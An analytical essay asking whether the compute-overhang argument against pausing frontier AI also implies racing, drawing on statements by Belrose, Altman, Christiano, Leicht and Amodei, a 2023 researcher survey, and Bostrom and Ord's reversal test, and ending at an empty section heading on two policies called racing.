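# Does the compute overhang argument against pausing AI also justify speeding it up?

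## What a compute overhang is, and how the objection runs

A compute overhang is a gap between how capable AI systems could be with the available chips and methods and how capable existing systems are. "Compute" means computing power, and older texts use the term "hardware overhang". The idea comes up mostly in arguments about an AI pause, a temporary stop to building more capable frontier AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to pause for six months. Opponents replied that chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so capabilities would jump once it ended.

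Halt advocates, who want frontier development to stop temporarily or indefinitely, have a tempting answer to this objection. They can argue that if unused chips are the danger, the safe course would be racing, which means deliberately advancing AI faster than it would otherwise advance, to use up the chips. Since most people who worry about AI risk don't want to race, they can conclude that something must be wrong with the worry about overhangs.

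*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, gives a narrower definition that is easier to measure. On this definition, an overhang exists to the extent that leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable, mainly through larger training runs, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a lab has the chips, money and know-how for a useful run of 10^28. The overhang is then two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. Counting chips alone can overstate the overhang, because a lab that has never managed a run of 10^27 may waste much of the computing in its first attempt at 10^28.

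The term "compute overhang" covers two different kinds of spare capacity. One is an inference overhang, which is spare capacity for running a finished model rather than training it. A commenter on the AI Impacts piece guessed that OpenAI needed about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, to train GPT-4, and that about eight could run it. If so, the machines that trained the model could then have run about 1,250 copies of it at once. The commenter expected the mismatch to grow, because a model three times as large takes roughly nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run. The fear is that on the day developers finished a dangerous system, there would be enough hardware to run a very large number of copies of it.

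A training overhang, by contrast, means there are enough chips to train a much larger model than any built so far. A cap on training runs creates this overhang directly. It increases the inference overhang only indirectly, by letting more chips accumulate before the next big model arrives, and the inference overhang was already large without a pause.

Three inputs can build up while the largest systems stay the same size. Chips get cheaper, faster and more numerous. Researchers find better algorithms, which need less computing for the same capability. And companies may become willing to spend more on a single training run, which can create an overhang even without a pause. The three multiply, so if chips halve in price, algorithms become twice as efficient and budgets double, a lab can do the equivalent of a run eight times the size.

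A commenter called Logan, replying to the post *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, did this multiplication for a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, give a factor of 64. Algorithms, which Logan assumed improve at least as fast, give another 64. Budgets that double every year add a factor of 8, for a total of about 32,000. The chip figure looks much too high, because it is based on how much faster one consumer graphics card ran finished models than its predecessor did. If chip performance per dollar instead doubles every two and a half years, a rate that opponents of a pause have used, chips improve by a factor of about 2.3 in three years. The total then falls to about 1,200, which is still an enormous jump if it comes all at once.

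The inputs might not keep growing at their old rates during a pause. The post Logan was answering points out that AI companies' demand drives much of the growth. If the companies cannot do larger runs, chip makers have less reason to invest in new designs and factories, investors put less into research, and fewer people enter the field. Logan replied that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also sells to video gamers, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. Both points seem right but incomplete to me, so how fast the inputs would grow depends on what exactly the pause stops.

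Capping the largest training runs would leave most of the demand for chips and better algorithms in place, while stopping all AI research would remove much of it.

### The case against pausing

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, estimated how much hardware could improve during one. In a passage that the campaign group PauseAI reproduces in *Mitigating pause failures*, Belrose notes that the price-performance of graphics processors doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If a pause doesn't restrict chip research, Belrose argues, the doubling will continue, and AI systems will run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If the pause then ends all at once, every lab can immediately train on the better hardware, and capabilities will rise quickly and discontinuously. This could cause a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few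 AI systems far surpass all earlier ones in a very short time.

Belrose argues that a jump in capabilities would harm alignment work (getting AI systems to do what people intend) because that work depends on a feedback loop. Researchers watch a system misbehave, choose a correction, and test again. The loop works well when each system is only modestly stronger than the last, because researchers can then use well-tested older systems to help check the new one. During a pause they have only the old systems to study, and after it they get much stronger ones with little time to study each. Belrose thinks that nearly all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI lies in fast takeoffs, so the harm outweighs any safety research the pause allowed. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but Belrose doubts that a careful schedule is politically realistic, and even with one, the chips that labs could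 legally use would improve faster than they would have without a pause.

Some people also applied the argument to the proposed six-month pause. They said it would slow progress in algorithms a little and progress in chips not at all, so it would only replace six months of gradual progress with one leap at the end. This version looks weak as far as chips go, because at Belrose's own doubling time their price-performance improves by about 15 per cent in six months. The rest of the leap would have to come from more chips, better algorithms or bigger budgets. The argument is strongest for long pauses. Matthew Barnett warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that capabilities could jump "almost overnight" when a pause ended, and that a longer pause could lead to a larger jump. The concern is still current. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts an overhang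 of chips or algorithms among the ways a pause could leave the world worse off than steady progress.

A toy example shows how much the speed of the rebound matters. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* uses a hypothetical capability scale from 0 to 10, with dangerous systems at 10. Here, each step represents one year.

- With no pause, AI gains one point a year. It reaches 10 in year ten, and researchers have a year with each new level of system.
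- With a nine-year pause and a complete rebound, AI stays at 0 until year nine and then gains all ten points in a single year. Danger arrives on the same date as before, and researchers have about five weeks with each level.
- With a nine-year pause and no rebound, AI resumes at one point a year and reaches 10 in year nineteen. Researchers lose nothing and gain nine years.
- With a nine-year pause and a rebound at two points a year, AI reaches 10 in year fourteen. Researchers gain four years overall but have only six months with each level.

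A pause is a clear loss only if the rebound is complete. If the rebound is partial, the pause is a trade-off, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much more researchers learn from a month with an advanced system than from a month with an old one. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between a full rebound and none, but does not claim to know where. It adds that a rebound can happen only if someone evades the restriction or lifts it suddenly. If the restriction holds, or governments relax it slowly, labs cannot use the overhang, however large it grows.

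The strength of the conclusion that an opponent of a pause wants to draw also matters. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that a pause would do net harm from the claim that it would merely help less than its supporters expect. The weaker claim is easy to accept and is no reason to race. The halt advocate disputes the claim of net harm.

### The parity objection

Call that answer the parity objection. In full it runs as follows.

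1. Suppose the overhang argument is sound: a pause does harm on balance, because it widens the gap between what chips and methods could support and what developers have built, and a wider gap means a more abrupt jump later.
2. If widening the gap does harm on balance for that reason, then narrowing the gap does good on balance for the same reason.
3. Racing narrows the gap.
4. So racing does good on balance (from 1, 2 and 3).
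5. But racing does not do good on balance.
6. So the overhang argument is not sound (from 4 and 5, holding on to 2 and 3).

This is a *reductio*, which refutes a line of reasoning by showing that it leads to a conclusion its proponents reject. The steps are valid, so anyone who wants to keep the overhang argument has to give up one of the other premises. Some people do accept the racing conclusion, or something near it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the reasons people give against a slowdown, that faster progress might be smoother and therefore safer. The objection doesn't work against these people unless somebody shows independently that racing is bad. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't show that a pause would be good. Belrose also expects a pause to push research into countries with laxer rules, and that worry doesn't depend on the argument about chips.

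Premise 2 assumes the most. A pause and a race each have many effects besides changing the size of a gap, and "on balance" covers all of them. The premise resembles what philosophers call the reversal test, under which anyone who opposes both increasing and decreasing something must explain why its current level is best. Premise 2 assumes that no such explanation exists, but there may be one.

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Training at the limit of the available chips does shrink a training overhang, and building a powerful system early, while the world has fewer chips to run it on, shrinks the inference overhang. But if a pause would weaken demand for chips, a race should strengthen it, and the new factories might widen the gap again. So a halt advocate who argues that a pause creates little overhang because it weakens chip demand also weakens premise 3. That may not matter much to the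 advocate, since the overhang argument would then already have failed at premise 1, without any appeal to parity.

This objection is a reconstruction, since no halt advocate seems to have published it in this form. The closest published argument is *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues against drawing out the hidden abilities of existing models to avoid surprises later, because removing this kind of overhang is the same thing as discovering capabilities faster. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model write out its reasoning step by step. A small group of enthusiasts knew the technique for a few years before it spread, a delay Conjecture considered good. Once the technique was public, labs began training models to use it, and capabilities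 rose.

Conjecture supplies two parts of the objection. It says that overhang reasoning implies capabilities work should go faster, and that anyone who gives unaligned AI more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe should find such work obviously bad. It does not use these claims to defend a pause against the overhang argument. A commenter on the 2026 post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* uses a similar form of argument on a different question, which is how anyone would know when it is safe to end a pause. The commenter replies that the argument is symmetric, since nobody knows when it is safe to keep scaling either.

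Campaigners for a pause have mostly answered in other ways. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore said that believing a pause would speed up capabilities at least made sense as a reason to oppose one. PauseAI calls the overhang a serious concern, though it also sees strong arguments that an overhang would not occur, and it supports pausing the relevant improvements in computing hardware too. Pausing hardware addresses premise 1 directly by stopping the chips from piling up, so this reply doesn't depend on any claim about racing.

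If the parity objection worked, it would defend even a pause that left chip research untouched against the overhang argument. Whether it works depends on whether people who oppose both a pause and a race can supply the missing premise, a reason against pausing that isn't also a reason to race.

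## What people have concluded from overhangs: statements and surveys

The parity objection works only against people who oppose racing, and at least one prominent person who worried about overhangs has come close to supporting racing.

### Altman's case for arriving early

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he distinguished how soon AGI arrives from how quickly the first AGI leads to much more powerful successors (the speed of takeoff). He wrote that "many of us" thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. An early arrival seemed easier to coordinate around and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow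 takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

The idea is that if AGI arrives while computing power is scarce, the first system may need a large share of the world's chips. Nobody could then run thousands of copies of it, or train a version a hundred times larger the following month, without waiting for factories to make more chips. If AGI arrived ten years later, those chips would already exist.

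This comes close to the racing conclusion, but it is a view about which future would be safest and doesn't advise anyone to speed up. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also expects that AGI developers will later need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", and suggests that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing used for new models. The plan, then, is to reach AGI soon and go slowly from there. But a lab that slows down while chip factories keep running also creates an overhang. To be consistent, Altman would have to say that an overhang is worth creating only once AGI is near.

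*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this argument at more length and adds the claim that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Suppose that hurrying brings AGI three years earlier and stretches the takeoff from six months to twelve. The world then loses 36 months of ordinary time and gains six months of takeoff, so this is worthwhile only if a month of takeoff is worth more than six ordinary months. The essay accepts that even if a slow takeoff is safer and an early arrival makes one more likely, an early arrival may not be the safest path, because other approaches might improve safety more.

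Some readers of Altman's statement doubted even that an early arrival of AGI would mean a small overhang. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that AI companies still had plenty of room to use more computing power, so if AGI came very soon, they could scale it up at once. Another commenter thought Altman was comparing early AGI with what would happen if everyone put off work on AGI for ten years, when chips would have improved so much that it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

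The first commenter replied that "AGI in ten years" then covers two cases. Researchers could work steadily for ten years and succeed, or they could stop for ten years and succeed almost immediately after resuming. The worry about AGI on a laptop is mainly about stopping. It is a reason not to pause, but it doesn't show that working faster than usual would be better than working at the usual speed. If that is what Altman meant, the 2023 passage is a much better argument against pausing than for racing.

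### What Altman's chip-building shows

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt, answer the racing argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* They write that some people concerned about AI's dangers have argued "over the past decade or so" for advancing as quickly as possible. This account comes from opponents of the view, but it suggests Altman was not the first to hold it.

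Yudkowsky and Soares call the idea "practically a non sequitur", and what they mean by this is fairly specific. In their view the unsolved problem is that developers grow AI systems through training and don't know how to make them reliably care about what their designers intend. Growing more of these systems at the earliest possible moment doesn't solve it. (They also have technical reasons to doubt that racing would keep progress gradual.)

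If they are right, the case against pausing is also weaker. Belrose's main objection to a pause was that it would deprive researchers of gradual experience with slightly stronger systems. Someone who thinks such experience does little for alignment can answer that objection directly, without having to argue that the same reasoning would recommend a race.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call the overhang argument Altman's "excuse" for rushing ahead, and say he showed it was hollow by rushing to build much more computing hardware. A commenter on the forum post had made the same complaint about Altman's fundraising for chip manufacturing, asking why someone worried about a compute overhang would want to speed up AI chip development.

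How inconsistent this is depends on which overhang Altman was worried about. If he meant a training overhang, a lab can build as many chips as it likes without adding to the overhang, as long as it trains larger models on them as soon as they arrive. But in 2023 he seems to have been arguing that AGI would be safer if it arrived early because fewer chips would exist at the time, and building chips faster works directly against that. Altman could reply that competitors would have built the chips anyway, or he may simply have changed his mind. In either case, the 2023 argument would not explain what OpenAI was doing.

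The inconsistency is evidence about Altman's motives. If the worry about overhangs didn't affect what Altman did about chips, it may not have been the real reason for moving fast, and the endorsement of a chief executive who profits from moving fast should count for less. But the inconsistency is very weak evidence about whether the argument is sound, which depends on its premises and logic. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to agree. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that most such arguments fail on their merits, and advise readers not to give an argument extra weight because an AI executive made it.

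Other people doubted the statement from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* begins with an imagined promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. One commenter on the forum post offered some evidence on the other side, noting that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 described postponing the model's release to reduce acceleration, which would be surprising if the company thought an early arrival of AGI was safer.

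By September 2026 Altman, who made the best-known statement of the racing conclusion, publicly favoured pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier progress without stopping it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 plan already included slowing down at critical junctures. Altman may also still believe that arriving early was the safer choice.

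### Milder conclusions from the same reasoning

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, used overhang reasoning to reach a weaker conclusion. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. RLHF makes models more useful as well as better behaved, so critics worried that research on it had sped up the whole field.

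Christiano answered that avoiding RLHF "at best introduces an important overhang". People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Slowing the growth of training runs would have a similar effect, because spending would start from a lower level and rise faster later. He expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

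The word "most" is important here. Suppose that avoiding RLHF initially delays dangerous AI by ten months, and faster progress later takes back eight of them. The net delay is two months. If research instead speeds up the field by ten months, and slower progress later offsets eight of them, the net loss is only two months. Overhang reasoning applies equally in both directions in this example, as the parity objection requires, but it doesn't recommend racing, because slowing down is still slightly good and speeding up is still slightly bad.

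Christiano can therefore accept that if an overhang counts against pausing AI, it also counts in favor of speeding it up, and still oppose racing. But it also follows that an overhang of this size isn't enough to show that a slowdown does net harm, as Belrose's argument requires.

People have sometimes read Christiano as saying more than this. In one online exchange, a critic conceded that an earlier description was mildly misleading because readers might think Christiano favoured some work mainly to speed up AI. The critic changed it to say that the benefits of preventing overhangs could largely offset the harms of speeding up AI. A reader still made the minor objection that preventing overhangs only makes a side effect less bad, and that the research needs a separate benefit to be worth doing.

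Christiano did come closer to the racing conclusion on language-model agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps. Christiano argued that if these agents are weak only because few people have worked on them, the neglect creates "dry tinder", because investment will rise quickly once the incentives grow and developers will make all the easy improvements in a short time. Christiano thought that investing more now would significantly slow progress later, and counted this among the ways that a better understanding of agents would improve safety. This kind of overhang consists of neglected methods and does not require unused chips. Conjecture drew the opposite conclusion about the same kind of work when it argued against drawing out the hidden abilities of existing models.

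In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed several arguments for speeding up AI that she had heard in conversations with people worried about AI risk. One is that faster progress would be smoother. Another, which also underlies Christiano's remarks, is that speeding up now might force progress to be slower later.

The remaining two were about when safety research is worth doing, and don't depend on overhangs. Some people thought safety work goes best just before dangerous AI arrives, so the best strategy is to get as close to it as possible, then stop and do the work. This combines a race with a pause, and its supporters have to hope that the pause is long enough and that nobody uses the overhang that builds up during it. Others thought safety work done far in advance is nearly useless, in which case a delay does no harm but gains little.

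Grace endorsed none of these arguments. Grace's first guess was that slowing down at least some AI research is probably a good idea. The list shows that arguments for speed were circulating among people who feared extinction, but not how many of those people believed them.

### Opposing both a pause and a race

Some people accept the overhang argument against one kind of pause but still want another kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises the 2023 debate in which Belrose took part, reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous. Many had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause, but the debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend a pause that simple. One reason for thinking it would make things worse was overhang, and the other was that countries and companies that ignored the pause would catch up with those that observed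 it.

Belrose would find it harder than most to oppose a race as well. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose calls a pause likely net-negative "insofar as it increases the risk of such discontinuities", which leaves open that a race could do harm in other ways. But Belrose also thinks that nearly all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from abrupt jumps, and that even slightly abrupt futures are significantly riskier than smooth ones. If so, there is a strong case for any policy that makes progress smoother. To oppose a race because of misalignment risk, Belrose would probably have to argue that it makes progress less smooth.

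Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI policy, opposes a pause mostly for reasons other than the overhang argument. In March 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht replied in *Press Play To Continue* that AI development was going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, and gave three reasons. The first is that several private companies lead the field, so no government or monopolist controls it. The second is that liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. The third is that there is "little to no 'compute overhang'", because researchers found the necessary methods about as early as they could have, and those methods always need nearly all the computing power that exists. He argues that the need for more hardware limits the speed of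 progress, which gives people time to deal with risks as they appear, and that governments only have to watch a few large companies with a lot of visible infrastructure.

Leicht fears that a pause would sacrifice these advantages. In a later exchange with a critic, Leicht argued that a pause would hurt the companies' finances and divert some of their chips to other uses, but would not end the pursuit of advanced AI. In Leicht's view, determined developers would look for other routes, perhaps ones that avoid the big data centres that governments can monitor. AI would then depend less on scarce hardware, which would make an overhang more likely.

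This comes close to an argument for racing, but it is about the past. If it was lucky that researchers found the key methods so early, then it was good that they hadn't gone more slowly. Leicht doesn't recommend more speed. The essay proposes transparency rules and whistleblower protections first, then independent audits of AI companies, then narrow regulations to fix any problems the audits find.

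Most of the essay is about politics. Leicht argues that a pause bill could pass only with support from a loose coalition worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. That coalition would probably settle for a pause in the United States alone, since an international treaty is much harder to get, and development would then move to other countries. None of this depends on overhangs, so most of the case against a pause would still hold even if everything Leicht says about them were wrong.

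Leicht views a slowdown much more favourably. ChinaTalk's August 2026 interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, summarises Leicht's view that a pause wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might. In November, Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) called a pause a "blunder" because development would stop and then resume in a worse position. Pacing means going faster when security and resilience are good enough and slower when institutions can't keep up. Leicht gives the examples of defenders against cyberattacks, who may still be struggling with one powerful model when a freely available equivalent comes out, and of bills, which can take longer to pass than the next generation of models takes to build.

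One of Leicht's three methods of pacing is to limit the resources that go into AI development, above all computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) sets out a detailed proposal by Larsen and Dean for doing this. Such a limit deliberately leaves labs able to train more capable models than they do, which is an overhang on the AI Impacts definition. Someone who opposed pauses mainly because of overhangs ought to be uneasy about it. Leicht instead worries that companies could easily game input limits, which again suggests that overhangs are a minor part of the case.

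Ben Thompson, who writes about the business of technology, uses "overhang" to mean a gap that opens up as models advance, rather than unused chips. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he argues that pacing would be useful to the leading labs because it would give them time to reduce these gaps. Overhangs in this sense can serve as an argument for slowing down, so it helps to check which sense a writer means before counting them on either side.

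### Amodei's grounds, and a reply from people who want a pause

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and opposes both extremes explicitly. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on 30 November. It calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons:

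- authoritarian states must not build AI first
- AI will bring great benefits
- developers can build it safely, and Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

None of these is about overhangs, so the parity objection as it stands doesn't apply to Amodei. But two of them raise a similar problem. If postponing cures for diseases is a reason not to delay, then getting them sooner is a reason to speed up. And if authoritarian states must not get there first, a bigger lead looks better than a smaller one. Amodei answers that these gains must be weighed against a danger that grows with speed. This is at least the right kind of answer, because it gives a reason to prefer an intermediate speed. But it doesn't show what that speed is, or why it should be above zero for the next year or two.

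Zvi Mowshowitz presses this last point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The worry about authoritarian states seems to depend on American companies pausing while China does not. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included everyone would be desirable, and suspects that the answer is no. The whole argument would then depend on the benefits of AI and the belief that developers can make it safe, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay for that belief.

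Amodei also disagrees with Belrose about how much researchers can still learn from existing systems. In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. He was arguing for pacing, but this would support a pause just as much. If current models are that informative, researchers lose less by waiting for the next ones.

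The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied the day after Amodei's second essay and asked for more than he had proposed. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland says development should resume as slowly as it can without the United States losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time alignment needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

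Lifland also gives estimates of how much delay Amodei's measures would cause. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Postponing a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

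By these estimates, a six-week pause in pretraining would delay progress by less than a tenth of that time, presumably because other research continues during the pause. An opponent of pausing could cite this as evidence that progress catches up afterward. Lifland, who wants a pause, concludes that it should be broader and restrict research as well as training runs. The estimates come from the group's own model and have wide uncertainty.

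### What surveys can add

Public statements come from people with strong views, and often a commercial interest in the answer, while surveys also reach other people. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was about what pace of AI progress would be best for humanity's future. The answers were as follows.

| Preferred pace | Share of answers |
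|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

In total, 38.4 per cent wanted faster progress and 34.7 per cent wanted slower. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* notes that three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress. Advocates of a halt therefore can't claim that AI researchers in general agree in rejecting racing. The figures also don't show much support for a halt, although stopping altogether was not one of the five answers.

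The parity objection is aimed at a smaller group, people who take the risk seriously. In the same survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The totals don't show how many of them were among the 38.4 per cent who wanted more speed. The two groups could overlap a great deal or not at all, since even if 51 per cent were worried, the other 49 per cent could include everyone who wanted more speed.

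The answers also don't show why respondents gave them. A researcher who chose the current speed might fear an overhang, enjoy the work, or think that any change would probably be for the worse. The answers date from 2023, before AI systems did much of the work of building their successors and before the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower progress.

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers in particular on this question. Most people who worry about AI risk plausibly reject racing, but that claim rests on the public positions of some of them, and nobody has tallied the views of the rest.

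## When "slowing is harmful" implies "speeding up helps"

The parity objection depends on a step from "slowing down would make things worse" to "speeding up would make things better". That step is often reasonable, but it needs an extra assumption. If a slower train would make the passengers late, a faster one would get them there early. But a patient who would get sicker on half the usual dose of a drug may also get sicker on double the dose.

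Let s be the speed of frontier AI progress, s₀ the present speed, and V(s) the value of the outcome at speed s. "Slower is worse" means that V falls when s drops below s₀, and "faster is better" means that V rises when s goes above s₀. If V is smooth and still rising at s₀, both are true, at least for small changes. If V peaks at s₀, any change makes things worse. V could also have a kink at s₀, where it abruptly stops rising and either levels off or falls.

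A pause complicates this because it reduces the speed to zero. Someone can think that V(0) is much lower than V(s₀) and that the best speed lies between 0 and s₀. Stopping would then be bad, slowing down somewhat would be good, and racing would be bad. This is roughly Amodei and Leicht's position when they reject a pause and favour pacing. They never claimed that slower is worse in general, so their view implies nothing about racing.

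Near a smooth peak at s₀, the loss grows with the square of the change in speed, so a slowdown half as large does about a quarter of the harm. Someone who thinks that a slight slowdown and a slight acceleration would both be serious mistakes therefore has to assume a very sharp peak or a kink at s₀.

### The reversal test

Going from "slowing is harmful" to "speeding up helps" isn't a valid inference, but it can still be a reasonable default. This is the idea behind the reversal test, which the philosophers Bostrom and Ord proposed in *The Reversal Test* (2006). The paper is about raising human intelligence, which many people expected to have bad consequences overall, even if done safely. Most of these people would also reject lowering intelligence, so they seem to believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it.

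The test applies to anything that can vary continuously. If people think that both raising and lowering it would have bad consequences overall, they have to explain why no change could improve things. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord say, "we have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias", an irrational preference for whatever happens to exist. A quantity with a wide range of possible values usually has only a few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the actual value were one of them.

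Status quo bias seems to be common. In one study that Bostrom and Ord describe, Californian electricity customers were asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some already had a much more reliable supply than the others. In that group, 60.2 per cent chose the combination they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable one that the other group had. In the group with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep what they had, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable group's combination.

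The present speed of AI progress came out of competition between companies, the supply of chips and investors' willingness to pay. Nobody picked it because it was safest, so a halt advocate can fairly ask why it should be the best speed. But failing to explain this isn't a contradiction, and it doesn't show which of the two opinions is mistaken. Someone who admits to status quo bias about AI could fix it by supporting either a pause or a race.

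### What would count as an answer

Bostrom and Ord consider several ways to justify the claim that the current value of something is best. One is that evolution has probably found a good value for some traits, such as the ratio of heart size to body size. Competition between AI companies is also a kind of selection process, but it rewards revenue and market share, so there is no reason to expect the most profitable speed of AI development to be the safest.

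Transition costs are more promising. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it gained, so someone can oppose the change without believing that the present arrangement is best. The overhang argument is similar. Belrose fears harm from the restart after a pause, and that harm would not arise if progress were slow and stayed slow. A race has no such restart, so an objection to restarts gives no reason to think that racing would help.

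People can also appeal to risk. If a change might bring small gains or enormous losses, it may be prudent to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty by itself doesn't favour the status quo, since things may also turn out better than anyone expected. What matters is whether the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. With AI there is the further problem that people who worry about catastrophe already think the present course is risky. (Bostrom and Ord also discuss the view that only benefits to people who will exist anyway count morally. This might make early benefits from AI count for more, but it doesn't single out one speed as best.)

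There may be other answers. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that their test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Complete cessation and an all-out race are about as far apart as two AI policies can be, so it would not be surprising if the best speed lay somewhere between them. The test therefore gives little reason to doubt someone who rejects only these two policies, but much more reason to doubt someone who thinks that both 5 per cent slower and 5 per cent faster would be worse.

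Someone can also pass the test by wanting a change. Bostrom and Ord give the example of Michael Sandel, who argues against genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children. Sandel seems to think that parents already have too much influence, so he isn't defending the present amount. Similarly, people who want pacing don't have to defend the present speed of AI.

People who want to leave AI companies alone have a harder task. Bostrom and Ord point out that "the status quo" can mean either the present value of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. If AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, leaving companies alone could mean faster progress every year. Anyone who defends this as having the best consequences would have to explain why each year's speed is the right one for that year.

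Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop intelligence from rising, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

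Suppose an earthquake destroys a third of the world's chip factories and frontier AI progress slows down. Someone who opposes a pause because of overhangs has no particular reason to want governments to restore the old speed. Chips are scarce, so they aren't piling up unused, where they could cause a jump in capability later. This person worries about the gap between possible and actual capability, and cares about speed only when it changes that gap.

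### Why the gap produces a kink

Let P be the capability that the available chips and methods could support, and A the capability of the best system that anyone has built. The overhang is the larger of zero and the difference between them:

overhang = max(0, P − A)

Suppose labs already build the most capable systems their chips and methods allow, so that A equals P and the overhang is zero. If P then grows by g each year and A grows by s, the overhang after t years is max(0, (g − s) × t). A complete pause on building more capable systems sets s to zero, so the overhang grows by g every year if chips and methods keep improving as before. If s equals g, the overhang stays at zero. Labs can't keep s above g for long without more chips or better methods, because they can't build systems that their existing chips and methods won't support.

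If we count only harm from the overhang, V therefore rises until s reaches g and is flat beyond that point. Anyone who thinks extra speed does some harm of its own can then oppose both pausing and racing, because a pause creates an overhang and a race has none to reduce in exchange for the harm it does.

This also explains why the present should be at a corner, since competing labs have good reason to use all the chips they can get. Competition is a poor guide to the safest speed of progress, but it can keep the overhang small even if nobody at the labs cares about safety. Some overhang might remain, since a lab may still be able to do a much larger training run by raising more money or buying computing time from other companies.

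Leicht's claim that there is "little to no" compute overhang therefore matters more than it first seemed. If it is true, overhangs give no reason to race, even to someone who accepts the overhang argument against pausing. Otherwise, the corner lies at a higher speed than the present one, and racing would close part of a real gap.

The answer to the parity objection also depends on the kind of overhang. The training overhang could plausibly be close to zero, but the inference overhang is large even without a pause. So people who mainly fear a sudden jump in the number of AI copies can't use the kink to explain why they oppose a race.

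They might still be able to say that the two effects differ in size. If doubling the gap more than doubles the harm, widening the gap adds more harm than narrowing it by the same amount removes. Racing would then have some benefit, but a moderate harm of another kind could outweigh it.

### Two policies called racing

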